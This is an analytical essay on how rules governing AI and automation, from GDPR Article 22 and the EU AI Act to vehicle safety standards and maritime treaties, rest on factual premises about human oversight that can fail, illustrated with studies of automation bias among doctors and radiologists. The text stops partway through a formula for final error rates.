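# Detecting when AI rules rest on false assumptions about how systems are used

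## How a rule comes to depend on facts about use

Rules on artificial intelligence (AI) usually require an organisation to do something, such as test a product, keep records or put a person in charge of a decision. Whether this protects anyone depends on facts about how people use the technology, and lawmakers can get those facts wrong. Legal scholars have studied such mistakes since well before the current AI rules, mostly in fields such as data protection and electronic payments.

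Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. In a benefits office, software might score each claim and recommend payment or refusal. An official opens the file and approves the recommendation four seconds later, and does this several hundred times a day. Because a person took part, the office records the decision as human and doesn't consider Article 22 further. The claimant receives a refusal that no person has considered, which is what the article was meant to prevent.

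The office's reasoning holds only if the person who signs off on a decision has actually made it. This is a factual premise, meaning a statement about the world that must be true for a rule to achieve its purpose, whether or not the rule states it. Many rules on AI depend on other factual premises, such as that customers use a product for the purpose its maker declared, or that a system under test cannot affect anyone outside the test.

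Years ago, data protection authorities noticed the weakness in Article 22. Their joint guidelines, which the Spanish authority AEPD quotes in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, bar organisations from "fabricating human involvement". A decision still counts as solely automated if someone routinely applies machine-made profiles without any influence on the result. Courts have also ruled on what "solely" covers. The guidelines and rulings repair the legal test, but an authority still has to investigate to learn which offices have officials who spend only four seconds on a decision.

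### Reed's embedded business models

Chris Reed, a professor of electronic commerce law at Queen Mary University of London, explained why competent drafters build rules on premises they never examined, and his explanation still fits. *The Law of Unintended Consequences* (Reed, 2007) argues that regulators govern what people do with a computer, not the computer itself. To decide which behaviour to influence, they need a picture of how people use the technology or soon will. Reed calls this picture a business model, using "business" to mean any activity. The picture does no harm as an aid to thinking, but when drafters write it into definitions and duties, the rule fits only those who work in the way the drafters imagined. Because many AI users are not businesses, "embedded model of use" is a clearer name for the picture of who uses a technology, and how, that drafters build into a rule's definitions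 and duties. Each embedded model is a set of factual premises.

Reed's main example is the EU's Data Protection Directive of 1995, the GDPR's predecessor. It grew out of a 1970 law of the German state of Hesse, a Swedish act of 1973 and a Council of Europe convention of 1981. In those years there were few computers outside universities, government departments and large corporations. Lawmakers had in mind an organisation with one mainframe, or perhaps a few, and little or no connection to anyone else's. Each dataset was in one physical place, on cards, tapes or disks, and only a small technical staff could access it. Lawmakers held this picture so firmly that the convention's article on scope refers to files seven times and to the processing of personal data once.

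The drafters of the Directive knew that by the early 1990s staff had personal computers on their desks. The European Commission's 1990 proposal still centred on the "file", but the 1992 version gave the concept less weight and the final text dropped it. Even so, Reed found that three elements of the mainframe model remained in the Directive.

| What the drafters took for granted | What people did instead | What became of the rule |
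|---|---|---|
| The organisation decides which personal data to collect, and can notify the authority first | Individual staff began collecting data on their own | Organisations notified categories so broad that the public learned almost nothing from them |
| A central "controller" determines the processing, and staff follow instructions | University academics, for example, set their own purposes and methods | On a strict reading nearly every academic was a controller, with a controller's full legal duties |
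| Using data abroad means sending a copy there | People read data remotely over networks | Limits on transfers to countries with weak protection missed remote access |

The third row mattered most. In the 2003 *Lindqvist* case, the European Court of Justice held that putting personal data on a web page was processing but not a transfer to the people around the world who could read it. Reed pointed out that, if the court was right, a company could avoid the transfer rules altogether by keeping its dataset in the EU and letting a contractor on another continent work on it remotely.

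These problems arose even though the drafters had not named a particular machine. They had aimed at technology neutrality, the principle that a law should set objectives and neither require nor favour a given technology, and by that standard they did well. The Directive applied to processing "wholly or partly by automatic means", which covers both punched-card readers and devices not yet invented. Reed found no provision that failed to apply to the technology of 2007. But neutral wording about machines does not remove assumptions about people. The word "transfer" is neutral about hardware, yet the drafters still took it to mean one person handing a copy to another. In *Recurring Dilemmas*, the legal scholar Bennett Moses (2007) was also sceptical of neutral drafting. She argued that it may treat existing technologies properly but cannot keep doing so as technology changes, and she looked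 instead to agencies, courts and law reform bodies that can adjust rules over time.

Reed did not think every embedded model was a mistake. Britain's Partnership Act of 1890 contains one, and it caused little difficulty because businesses had settled into that form long before Parliament wrote it down. With information technology, legislators tend to act before anyone knows how people will use it. Waiting can work, and Reed thought the United States was wise to decide in 1996 to leave electronic money alone until it became a significant means of payment. But most regulators are under too much pressure to wait, so his remedy starts with writing down the model behind the rule and comparing it with what users do now and are likely to do next. If anyone had written "cross-border use means sending a copy" while the Directive was under discussion, the error would have been plain, because organisations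 were already sharing data across borders over private networks. This argument relies on some hindsight, since a regulator in 1992 could have written down dozens of assumptions with little idea which of them would matter.

### Conditions of scope and safeguards

A premise can decide who comes under a rule, or it can be what makes the rule work for those already under it.

In Article 22, human involvement marks the rule's outer edge. If the involvement is a formality and nobody finds out, the people affected are outside the rule in practice, whatever the guidelines provide. The EU's AI Act, the 2024 regulation that sorts AI systems by risk, has a similar edge. Its heaviest duties fall on "high-risk" systems, among them systems for sensitive uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and access to public benefits. Two roles carry most of those duties. The provider develops the system, or has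 it developed, and supplies it under its own name; the deployer uses it in its work. Under Article 6(3), a system for one of the listed uses escapes the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk of harm, including because it does not materially influence the outcome of decisions. The conditions in the 2024 text cover four kinds of system:

- one that performs a narrow procedural task;
- one that improves the result of work a person has already completed;
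- one that detects patterns in earlier human decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence those decisions without proper human review;
- one that performs a task preparatory to an assessment.

A system that profiles people stays high-risk regardless. Otherwise the provider makes the assessment itself, before the product reaches the market.

Suppose a provider sells software that summarises long benefit files, and classes it as preparatory and therefore not high-risk. That classification assumes caseworkers will still read the files. If they read only the summary, an omission from it may decide the claim, and the claimant has lost the protections that come with a high-risk system. An inspector who works from a list of high-risk systems will never find the software.

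The Act's classification of a system starts from its intended purpose, which is the use that the provider states in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. An office may, however, buy a general writing assistant and use it to rank job applicants. The drafters foresaw this, so an organisation that changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk takes on the provider's duties. This is sensible, but it assumes that the office or someone else realises that the purpose has changed.

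Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use. Human oversight means that a person reviews an AI system's outputs or actions and has the power to change or stop them. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and halt the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. This safeguard works only if the overseer can and will notice when the output is wrong. If the overseer does not notice, the rule still applies to everyone it was meant to cover, but wrong outputs go through even though the provider has built the interface, the deployer has appointed a trained overseer, and the paperwork is in order. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which supervises the EU's own institutions,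 likewise says in a checklist on human intervention that how well oversight works depends significantly on its design and on what organisations do in practice (EDPS, 2026).

Article 14 does not bind anyone yet, because lawmakers amended the AI Act in 2026 and postponed the high-risk rules. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) lists the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Regulators therefore have time to test the premise before anyone's protection depends on it, but for now the evidence has to come from other settings.

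Some lawmakers have tried to close the gap in Article 22 by making the premise part of the legal test. The British replacement, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 22A*, depends on whether there was "meaningful human involvement" in the decision, and anyone judging that must consider how far profiling produced it. *Meaningful Human Intervention*, a consultation document from March 2025, reads the GDPR's "solely" in much the same way. This is an improvement, because an office can no longer rely on a signature alone. But whether involvement was meaningful is still a question of fact, and it is harder to answer than whether someone clicked a button.

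### A person who does not decide and a person who cannot judge

If the benefits official had an hour for each file and full authority to disagree with the software, the four-second problem would be gone. She might still be unable to tell a wrong recommendation from a right one, because the software draws on data she cannot see or because its mistakes look just like its correct answers.

Regulators need to distinguish these failures because their remedies have little in common. An official who does not decide needs a smaller caseload and managers who do not punish disagreement. An official who cannot judge gains little from more time and needs independent information about the case. If none exists, the rule needs a safeguard that does not depend on her. Review times also reveal a failure to decide more reliably than an inability to judge. Four-second approvals are strong evidence that nobody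 decided anything, but one-hour reviews are weak evidence that the reviewer could have caught an error.

Two measures help here, and people often confuse them. The override rate is the share of all AI recommendations that the reviewer rejects or changes. The catch rate is the share of the system's wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects. Suppose the software handles 2,000 claims a month and gets 100 wrong. The reviewer corrects 90 of those and also changes 30 recommendations that were right. The override rate is 120 out of 2,000, or 6%, and the catch rate is 90 out of 100, or 90%. An office can calculate its override rate from its records, but to calculate its catch rate it must first know which outputs were wrong. An override rate close to zero is equally consistent with a nearly faultless system and a reviewer who approves recommendations without checking them.

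Both failures appear in the EDPS's *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025), which has a chapter on flawed assumptions about oversight. *12 Myths About Automated Decision Making Systems Per the EDPS* (2025), a summary by the law firm Fox Rothschild, lists among the myths the beliefs that human supervision means a decision is not automated and that automation leaves human judgment unaffected. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* (Levitina, 2024) finds that both laws address oversight only to some extent and fall short on its quality. This finding matches the laws' wording. Article 14 comes closer than Article 22 to addressing whether the overseer can judge the output, but it leaves this to the system's designer, long before anyone oversees the system in use.

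### When the premise fails

Some rules rest on premises that were never true. In the 1990s, legislators in the United States and Australia wrote laws that treated internet service providers like publishers or film distributors, who look at material before they release it. Service providers couldn't do this with the traffic they carried, and Reed thought it unsurprising that both laws missed their aims. In the United States, the Supreme Court struck down the new criminal offences on free speech grounds. That left an immunity from civil suits, and by Reed's account service providers then did no policing at all. Australian providers met their obligations by giving customers filtering software, which technically minded children could adjust. Anyone could have found the error in 1996 by asking an engineer, without any later monitoring.

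Other premises were true when the rule was written and became false later. Bennett Moses describes American "fencing-out" statutes, under which a farmer could recover for damage by wandering cattle only if he had put up a lawful fence. The statutes were meant to keep the range open for drovers, and they did so as long as fencing a large tract cost too much. Once barbed wire let farmers fence their land cheaply, the statutes no longer kept the range open, though nobody had broken or amended them. A review at enactment would have found nothing wrong, so premises of this sort need checking more than once.

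Premises that hold on average but fail where the stakes are highest are the hardest to detect. Suppose that 90 of the 100 wrong outputs in the benefits office are small slips, such as a misread date, and 10 are false findings of fraud. If the reviewer corrects 88 of the slips and 2 of the fraud findings, her overall catch rate is still 90%, but it is only 20% for the claimants with the most to lose. An average hides this failure, as does any test made up mostly of routine cases. Another assumption on Fox Rothschild's list, that systems reliably hand control to a person in unusual situations, follows the same pattern. Most systems cannot judge their own limits well enough to do that, so the handover may fail in the very situations the designers planned it for.

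### Other ways for a rule to fail

A false premise is easy to confuse with non-compliance. If a rule would achieve its purpose when everyone followed it exactly, the problem is non-compliance, and the remedy is enforcement. If it would still fail, a premise is false. By this test, the benefits office is partly a case of non-compliance, because under the guidelines it should have applied Article 22. The overseer who follows every instruction under Article 14 and still misses the errors is a clearer example of a false premise.

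In practice, it can be hard to tell a rule that is merely disobeyed from one that rests on a false premise. *Does Technology Require New Law?* (Friedman, 2001) distinguishes technological changes that make a rule easier to break or harder to enforce from changes in the facts that justify a rule or that lawyers take for granted. But a false premise may also be the reason so many people disobey a rule. Reed concluded that only the very smallest organisations could comply fully with the 1995 Directive, because no university could know what data each of its academics kept. An auditor would have been right to report breaches everywhere, but stricter enforcement would not have fixed them.

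Disagreements about values are different from disagreements about facts, but the two are not always easy to separate. Crootof and Ard (2021), in *Structuring Techlaw*, consider speed limits for self-driving cars. A limit that exists because human drivers react slowly may rest on a false premise for a car that reacts faster, but faster reactions don't affect the case for a limit meant to save fuel and cut pollution. Nobody can call a rule's premise false without first settling what the rule is for, and people dispute that. Human oversight raises the same problem. The constitutional law blog Verfassungsblog (2025) discusses whether a person's mere presence brings accountability or is largely symbolic. A finding that officials catch few errors would be close to decisive against Article 22 for someone who wants fewer wrongful refusals, but someone who believes that a human being owes the claimant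 an answer, as a matter of respect, would still support it.

Finally, a rule with a false premise is in force but does not work as intended, while a gap in coverage means that no rule addresses the conduct. *A First Approach to Legal Obsolescence in an Age of Technological Change* (Salvador, 2026) draws this distinction after reviewing 62 works that call legal rules obsolete. It defines a rule as obsolete when changed circumstances have undermined its assumptions and made it less likely to do predominantly desirable things. It puts rules that were defective from the outset in a separate category, so the service provider laws of the 1990s would not count as obsolete. That separation makes sense for assigning blame, but it matters less to a regulator looking for rules that do not work.

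One of his cases shows how hard it can be to tell a gap from a false premise. American wiretapping law protected messages in transit. The Secret Service seized a computer, read the emails stored on it and deleted some, and a court found no violation of the statute. The statute was meant to protect private communications, and its drafters had supposed that protecting messages in transit would be enough, so what looks like a gap for stored email rests on a false premise.

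The broadest term for this is "regulatory disconnection", which the legal scholar Roger Brownsword uses for regulation that no longer fits the technology it is supposed to govern. The term covers gaps in the rules as well as false premises. Brownsword and Goodwin (2012) write in *Regulatory connection II* that regulation would ideally bind to a technology and evolve with it, but they find no method that guarantees this. Neutral drafting, delegated powers and purposive interpretation by courts can make hard law more flexible, and regulators can make self-regulation firmer. Every arrangement still has to balance flexibility against the need of firms and citizens to know what the rules require.

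AI agents make Article 14 harder to apply, much as networks do with the word "transfer". An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions, often many in a row, towards a goal that a person has set. The article's wording is neutral enough to cover agents, but its list of what an overseer must be able to do, such as interpret an output or decide to disregard it, most readily suggests a person looking at a single result. Someone who sets an agent's goal in the morning and reads its report in the evening may not have reviewed any individual result in between.

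## Reading the rules to find what they presume

The easiest place to look for factual premises is in the rules themselves. A reviewer goes through a body of law provision by provision and asks what must be true of the people and machines it covers for each provision to work. Reed wanted drafters to ask this before a rule took effect, but a regulator can still ask it decades later, without waiting for anyone to get hurt. Two of the most thorough reviews come from transport, where it is unusually easy to spot the premise that a person is driving the car or standing on the bridge of the ship.

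### Vehicle standards and the missing driver

New cars in the United States must meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which set minimum performance levels and test procedures for brakes, mirrors, airbags and much else. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes them. In August 2015 NHTSA hired the Volpe Center, a research centre in the same government department, to find the standards that might obstruct automated vehicles.

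For its March 2016 report, the Volpe Center team read the standards in two ways. In a "driver reference scan", the team looked for explicit or implicit mentions of a human driver, whom the regulations define as the occupant "seated immediately behind the steering control system". Many standards mentioned one, for instance by requiring displays that the driver can see or controls that the driver can work by hand or foot. Such mentions cause no problem for a car that has a driver's seat and controls, so the team also devised 13 vehicle concepts, from cars with limited automation to driverless ones with unusual cabins, and checked the standards against those.

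The number of standards flagged depended heavily on the vehicle's design. For a highly automated vehicle that keeps its steering wheel and pedals, the team flagged 2 of the 63 standards. One is written for a car with a key that must be in position before the car shifts out of park, and the other for a brake worked by foot. For a fully self-driving vehicle without driver controls, the team flagged 32. These include a rule that the accelerator must return to neutral when the driver releases it, a rule on what the driver can see behind the car, and a stability test in which a machine turns the steering wheel.

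While Volpe was working, Google asked NHTSA how the standards would apply to a car it planned to build without a steering wheel or pedals. According to NHTSA's *Removing Regulatory Barriers for Vehicles With Automated Driving Systems* (2018), a request for public comment, the agency answered in February 2016 that it could treat the self-driving system as the "driver" in a variety of standards. But this reinterpretation didn't remove the assumption of a human driver from the tests. Several test procedures need a human test driver to perform set manoeuvres on a track, and a manufacturer can't validly certify a car unless NHTSA has some way to verify the claim.

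NHTSA's staff also found that the standards assume every vehicle carries at least one person, which is untrue of an automated delivery van. Searching the standards for "driver" would not reveal this assumption. The staff also recognised that finding a false assumption doesn't settle what should happen to the rule. Dashboard warning lights, for example, help someone who can drive. If nobody in the car can, NHTSA could keep the lights for the passengers, require that the automated system receive the same information (about an underinflated tyre, say), or drop the requirement.

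Amending the standards has taken far longer than reading them. NHTSA commissioned the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute to work out alternative tests and expected results for many of the standards within a year. NHTSA published one volume of that research covering 12 standards and a later volume covering 23. In *Removing Regulatory Barriers for Vehicles With Automated Driving Systems* (May 2019), the agency asked for comment on its crash avoidance standards. It finished adapting its crash protection standards in March 2022, six years after Volpe reported. In September 2025 the Department of Transportation announced three more rulemakings, on gear selection, windscreen wiping and defrosting, and lighting, all involving standards on Volpe's list. Volpe researchers had already looked for similar gaps and enforcement problems in the rules for commercial lorry and bus operators, in Perlman,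 Bogard and colleagues' *Review of the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Regulations for Automated Commercial Vehicles* (2018).

### Ship treaties and the absent master

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency through which governments agree shipping rules, began a similar review in 2017. Its Maritime Safety Committee finished in May 2021, after covering treaties on ship safety, collisions, crew training, and search and rescue, among others. As IMO (2021) described the exercise, reviewers considered four degrees of autonomy: a crewed ship with automated support, a remotely controlled ship with seafarers aboard, a remotely controlled ship without them, and a fully autonomous ship. They then placed each provision in one of four categories:

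- it applies to autonomous ships and prevents them from operating;
- it applies, does not prevent them, and needs no action;
- it applies and does not prevent them, but may need amendment or clarification, or may contain gaps;
- it does not apply to them.

For each provision they also judged whether the IMO could best deal with autonomous ships through interpretation, amendment, a new instrument or none of these. This scheme has an advantage over Volpe's search for obstacles because it can also include provisions that stop nobody from sailing but leave something uncovered.

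The committee gave high priority to the words "master", "crew" and "responsible person", whose meaning becomes unclear once a ship has no seafarers aboard. The rules also presume that people on the ship hear alarms on the bridge, keep watch, fight fires, secure cargo and help in rescues. The committee preferred to deal with all of this in a new code.

Two other IMO committees reviewed their own treaties and saw less need for change. IMO's *Autonomous shipping* reports that the Legal Committee found its conventions could generally accommodate autonomous ships without major adjustments, though it wanted more thought about how "fault", "negligence" and "intention" apply when autonomous technology causes harm. The Facilitation Committee, which looks after a convention on port formalities, found that three of its seven sections needed review or interpretation, three could stay as they were, and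 most of the remaining one did not apply to autonomous ships. The Legal Committee left out the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea because it is not an IMO treaty, although autonomous ships will have to comply with it, so a regulator that reviews only its own rules can easily miss a premise in another body's rules.

IMO (2026) announced the new code's adoption five years later, in May 2026. The code is voluntary and has applied to large cargo ships on international voyages since 1 July. The classification society DNV, which certifies ships, reports in *IMO MSC 111* (2026) that a human master remains responsible for the ship and need not be aboard, but must be able to intervene. This settles what "master" means, but it replaces one premise with another. The safeguard now depends on a person ashore noticing trouble in time and having a good enough connection to act on it.

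The IMO plans to check its new assumptions in an "experience-building phase", when it will collect and analyse operating data to find where the code needs amendment, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code for the Safety of Maritime Autonomous Surface* (2026). The Coast Guard expects a mandatory version to follow in 2030 and take effect in 2032. However, DNV notes that governments may adopt the mandatory code before that phase is complete.

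### Premises in laws about algorithms

Most of the vehicle and ship rules predate the machines that called their assumptions into question. Laws that governments wrote with algorithms in mind also rest on assumptions, usually about what people can do, and these are harder to check than whether a vehicle has a steering wheel.

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines what such laws expect of the human in the loop. Ben Green, then at the University of Michigan, collected 41 documents: 23 proposed or enacted laws, 8 pieces of official guidance, and 10 manuals, policies and court cases about controversial risk-scoring tools in American criminal justice and child welfare. He drew his categories from the texts instead of fixing them beforehand (inductive coding), and sorted each document by its central principle.

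Twenty of the documents restrict or attach conditions to decisions made "solely" by automated means, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Twelve of these also let the person affected ask for human intervention afterwards. Fourteen documents stress human discretion. Canada's directive for federal agencies, for example, requires a person to make the final decision when the likely impact is high, and the courts that allowed risk scores in criminal sentencing relied on the judge's freedom to disregard them. The remaining seven, including a Washington State law on facial recognition, call for "meaningful" human input.

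None of those seven documents defines "meaningful" precisely, but Green drew three requirements from them. The reviewer must be able to disagree with the algorithm, must understand how it works, and must weigh its advice alongside everything else relevant to the case. In his reading, all 41 documents assume without examination that people can oversee algorithms effectively. He found that policymakers rarely cited evidence for this assumption. When they did cite research on how people work with algorithms, they usually did so to express doubts, particularly about over-reliance.

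Green assembled his collection by searching for recent legislation, academic work and news, so these counts don't measure how common each approach is worldwide. Many legislatures outside Europe, including those of Kenya and Mauritius, followed the GDPR's model and adopted its wording along with a premise that nobody in Brussels had tested. The 20 laws on "solely" automated decisions therefore don't represent 20 separate judgements that the approach works. A false premise in a widely copied law will fail in many places, which is a reason to search across jurisdictions.

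Reed has since applied his earlier question to AI agents. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) examined four regimes: online platform regulation, data protection, British financial services regulation and the EU's AI Act. They looked at guidance and enforcement as well as legislation, but they did not code individual provisions, so they give no counts. They found the same three assumptions in all four regimes. The first is that a regulated firm can assess and control the risks of its own activities, including risks from technology it buys. The second is that people make the decisions and carry them out, so a regulator can judge performance by what a competent person would do. The third is that the firm can explain its decisions and the causes of its failures.

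Definitions in platform law can stop fitting how platforms are used. The EU's Digital Services Act covers material that one user provides and another requests. Many platforms now offer a generative AI tool that produces posts on request. Reed and colleagues cite an argument by the legal scholars Hacker, Engel and Mauer that the user and the platform's own AI provide such posts jointly, which would put the posts outside the Act. It's also doubtful whether someone scrolling through an endless feed has "requested" anything in it. Britain's Online Safety Act has a wider definition, which includes content that a user generates directly on the service. But if a company tells an AI agent to promote its business, and the agent decides by itself to have the platform's AI write and post an advertisement, it's unclear whether any user has generated that content.

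The British regulator Ofcom has already encountered this limit. When it investigated illegal AI-generated images on the platform X, it could examine whether X had assessed and reduced the risk of users encountering them, but it had no power to examine how the standalone Grok service created the images.

The assumption that a firm understands the technology it buys fails for a different reason. A company that trains a general-purpose model knows its limitations but not how each customer will use it. Another firm adapts the model for banking, knowing only some of those limitations. The bank that buys it knows its own customers and plans but may never hear about faults that either supplier has found, because the suppliers treat that information as confidential. Some risks also arise only when the parts work together, so neither supplier can tell the bank about them. Regulators nevertheless place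 most of the duties on the bank. They can try to make the assumption true. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, for example, requires firms to secure disclosure and cooperation from their outsourcing suppliers. Reed and colleagues, whose work Microsoft funded, want regulation to apply directly to the suppliers.

A reviewer should read enforcement policies as well as legislation, because they can change what a duty means in practice. Data protection law holds an organisation responsible for outcomes, whoever or whatever made the decision. When a poorly understood model flagged benefit claimants as likely fraudsters, the Dutch tax authority argued that no official had personally decided to discriminate, and the data protection authority rejected the defence. But British regulators' enforcement policies often treat compliance with guidance, or a good governance system, as a reason for leniency.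 This makes the duty closer to due diligence in practice, which again assumes that firms can foresee what their systems will do.

### Asking the public where rules no longer fit

A government can also ask the people who work under its rules to find the premises. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) did this in September 2025, with a notice in the Federal Register (2025). It wrote that most federal regimes predate modern AI and "often rest on assumptions about human-operated systems". It listed five:

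- people make decisions, and can document and explain them;
- legal responsibility falls on people, or on identifiable decision points within organisations;
- operations require human oversight, review or continuous supervision;
- rules on collecting, keeping and sharing data need not allow for the scale and reuse involved in AI training;
- products stay much the same after approval, so regulators can test and certify them once.

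The item on oversight is a legal requirement, not a factual assumption. The assumption behind it would be something like "a person can follow what the system is doing and step in usefully". The distinction matters because someone can object that a supervision duty is costly without identifying any fact that has changed.

OSTP then sorted the barriers that such rules create into five categories.

| Category | What it covers | Remedy that OSTP suggested |
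|---|---|---|
| Regulatory mismatch | Requirements that presume human operation but could still serve their goals if agencies applied them flexibly | Waivers, exemptions, pilot programmes |
| Structural incompatibility | Laws that require a human actor and leave agencies no flexibility | New legislation or comprehensive revision |
| Lack of clarity | Existing law that plausibly covers AI, without enough guidance on how | Guidance, standards, interpretive rules |
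| Direct hindrance | Rules aimed at AI itself, such as guidance that keeps federal staff from using it at work | None named |
| Organisational factors | Gaps in skills, capacity or acceptance, including agencies unaware of the flexibility they have | None named |

Mismatch and structural incompatibility are the two categories that deal directly with false premises. Separating them lets an agency determine whether it can act alone or needs Congress.

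OSTP gave the public until October to answer six questions, including which rules constrain AI, which waivers agencies underuse, and how to change incompatible laws while preserving their objectives. The Federal Register page records 793 comments. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 had directed OSTP to follow up with the relevant agencies, but OSTP did not commit to pursuing any idea it received and said it would not answer individual submissions. The replies did not prompt the three vehicle rulemakings of September 2025, which came earlier.

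An agency that asks only about barriers is likely to learn which false premises burden firms and to miss the ones that leave people unprotected. OSTP acknowledged that AI's benefits would not come through complete deregulation, but none of its six questions was about protections that had stopped working. Self-selection adds to the problem, because a firm knows which rule is delaying its product, while a benefits claimant whose file nobody read is unlikely to know there is anything to report.

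Volpe's figures show how this can happen. Volpe found problems with two of 63 standards for an automated car with a steering wheel, a reassuring result for a company that wants to sell one. But NHTSA pointed out in 2018 that the standards didn't cover a vehicle's ability to drive itself. They set requirements for the machine and assume a human driver, whose competence is a matter for state licensing. An automated car could therefore meet every applicable standard without a federal test of how well it drives. Nobody had asked Volpe to look for that gap, and regulators have since had to learn about it from other evidence, such as crash reports.

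A single request also catches only the mismatches that firms have met by the closing date. A rule that stops fitting a month later keeps imposing costs until somebody reopens the subject. Similarly, NHTSA's letter to Google had made part of Volpe's review out of date before the review was published. A standing review would help with premises that become false over time, but if it covered only barriers, it would repeat the same omission every round. It would be better for reviewers to ask both whom each rule obstructs without good reason and whom it no longer protects.

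### One clause, step by step

"Assumes human oversight" is too vague to test. A reviewer can identify a more exact assumption by examining a provision part by part. Under the US 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, for example, some software that gives health professionals recommendations about diagnosis or treatment is not a medical device, so its maker can sell it without clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). One condition is that the software enables the professional to "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that the maker does not intend the professional to rely primarily on them.

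Suppose a hospital buys software that suggests antibiotics.

1. **Actor:** the clinician who receives the suggestion. The maker claims the exemption, but the patient's protection depends on her.
2. **Act:** she reviews the reasons for the suggestion and reaches her own view.
3. **Condition:** the software shows her those reasons, and its maker does not intend her to rely primarily on the suggestion.
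4. **Premise:** when the software suggests an unsuitable antibiotic, clinicians working at their normal pace notice and prescribe something else.
5. **Measure:** the catch rate. Researchers could plant known errors in realistic cases and count how many the clinicians correct, with dangerous errors counted separately. A second group that sees the suggestions without the reasons would show whether the display makes any difference.

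Even when software meets the condition, whether the premise holds also depends on what the reviewer does. The statute requires software to enable a review but does not require anyone to carry one out. A maker can therefore comply fully while clinicians accept whatever appears on the screen. Clinicians may also read the reasons carefully and still miss an error, perhaps because the software left out an allergy they had no cause to suspect.

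The FDA came close to stating this premise in guidance it issued in 2022. It warned that automation bias increases in urgent situations, when the user has too little time to consider other information. It excluded software for time-critical decisions from the exemption, along with software that gave one specific recommendation instead of a list of options. In January 2026, the agency relaxed its position on single recommendations. It no longer intends to enforce device requirements against software that gives one, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions, including independent review.

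The change makes practical sense because padding a list with inferior treatments helps nobody. But it makes the exemption depend more on the clinician's review, since choosing from a list requires at least some comparison, while a clinician can accept a single suggestion with a click. Neither version of the guidance sets a minimum share of errors that clinicians must catch.

After these steps, a reviewer has a candidate premise and a way to test it, but doesn't yet know whether the premise is true. The Volpe team, which searched as broadly as possible, acknowledged this by describing its result as a list of standards for further review. Two years later, NHTSA was still asking the public whether the flagged provisions were in fact barriers. For vehicles the factual check is often easy, because anyone can see whether a car has a brake pedal. Premises about human abilities are harder to check.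 Green could challenge the premise he found in 41 policies only because he also had experiments on human reviewers. Similarly, a reviewer can't tell from the wording of the antibiotic clause how often clinicians catch bad suggestions.

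## Experiments on whether people can check AI decisions

Article 14 and the antibiotic clause are both based on the premise that a competent reviewer corrects the machine when it errs. Experiments test this premise most directly, because researchers can choose cases with settled answers or plant the errors themselves. This makes it easier for them than for a benefits office to measure what share of the machine's errors a reviewer catches.

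Doubts that people can check automated decisions are older than today's AI products. Researchers first described automation bias in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning. People with this bias may act on wrong advice or overlook a problem because the system failed to flag it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists evidence of both errors. Experimenters mostly give people wrong advice, so they have learned less about problems that both the person and the system miss.

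### Doctors who see wrong advice

In the summer of 2025, researchers in Pakistan ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors who had all taken a 20-hour course on language models, including how to evaluate their output. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o along with the usual reference works. Half the doctors got error-free recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. According to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, the doctors who got error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and those who got the errors scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

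The doctors were free to ignore ChatGPT, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% consulted it. So trained doctors who chose to ask for advice still followed some of the bad advice. Every participant had taken the course, so the trial can't show how much worse untrained doctors would have done. The trial also had no group that worked without ChatGPT.

Experience helps people catch AI errors, but only partly. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

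Citations are a popular remedy because they should let doctors check a claim against its source. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested this with CORA, a system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and answers with linked sources. Forty-six dermatology physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 questions unaided. They then saw CORA's answers, judged whether each source supported them, and could change their own answers. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% over 736 decisions. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

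The citations helped doctors reject some of CORA's wrong answers but also led them to accept others. In 48 decisions, the doctor was right at first and CORA was wrong. Doctors kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 decisions where no citation seemed to support CORA's, but in only 8 of the 23 where one seemed to. A doctor who reads a source and misjudges it has still done everything that a rule on independent review could require.

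CORA alone was right in 87.5% of the decisions, about five percentage points more often than the doctors who checked its answers. Of the 92 decisions where CORA was wrong, the doctors ended up right in 31, and in all 31 they had known the answer before they saw CORA's.

### When review adds errors

Whether review improves accuracy depends on three rates. Call the system's error rate *e*, the reviewer's catch rate *c*, and the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overturns *f*. The errors that the reviewer misses come to *e*(1 − *c*) of all cases, and the new ones that she introduces come to (1 − *e*)*f*. Together:

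final error rate = *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

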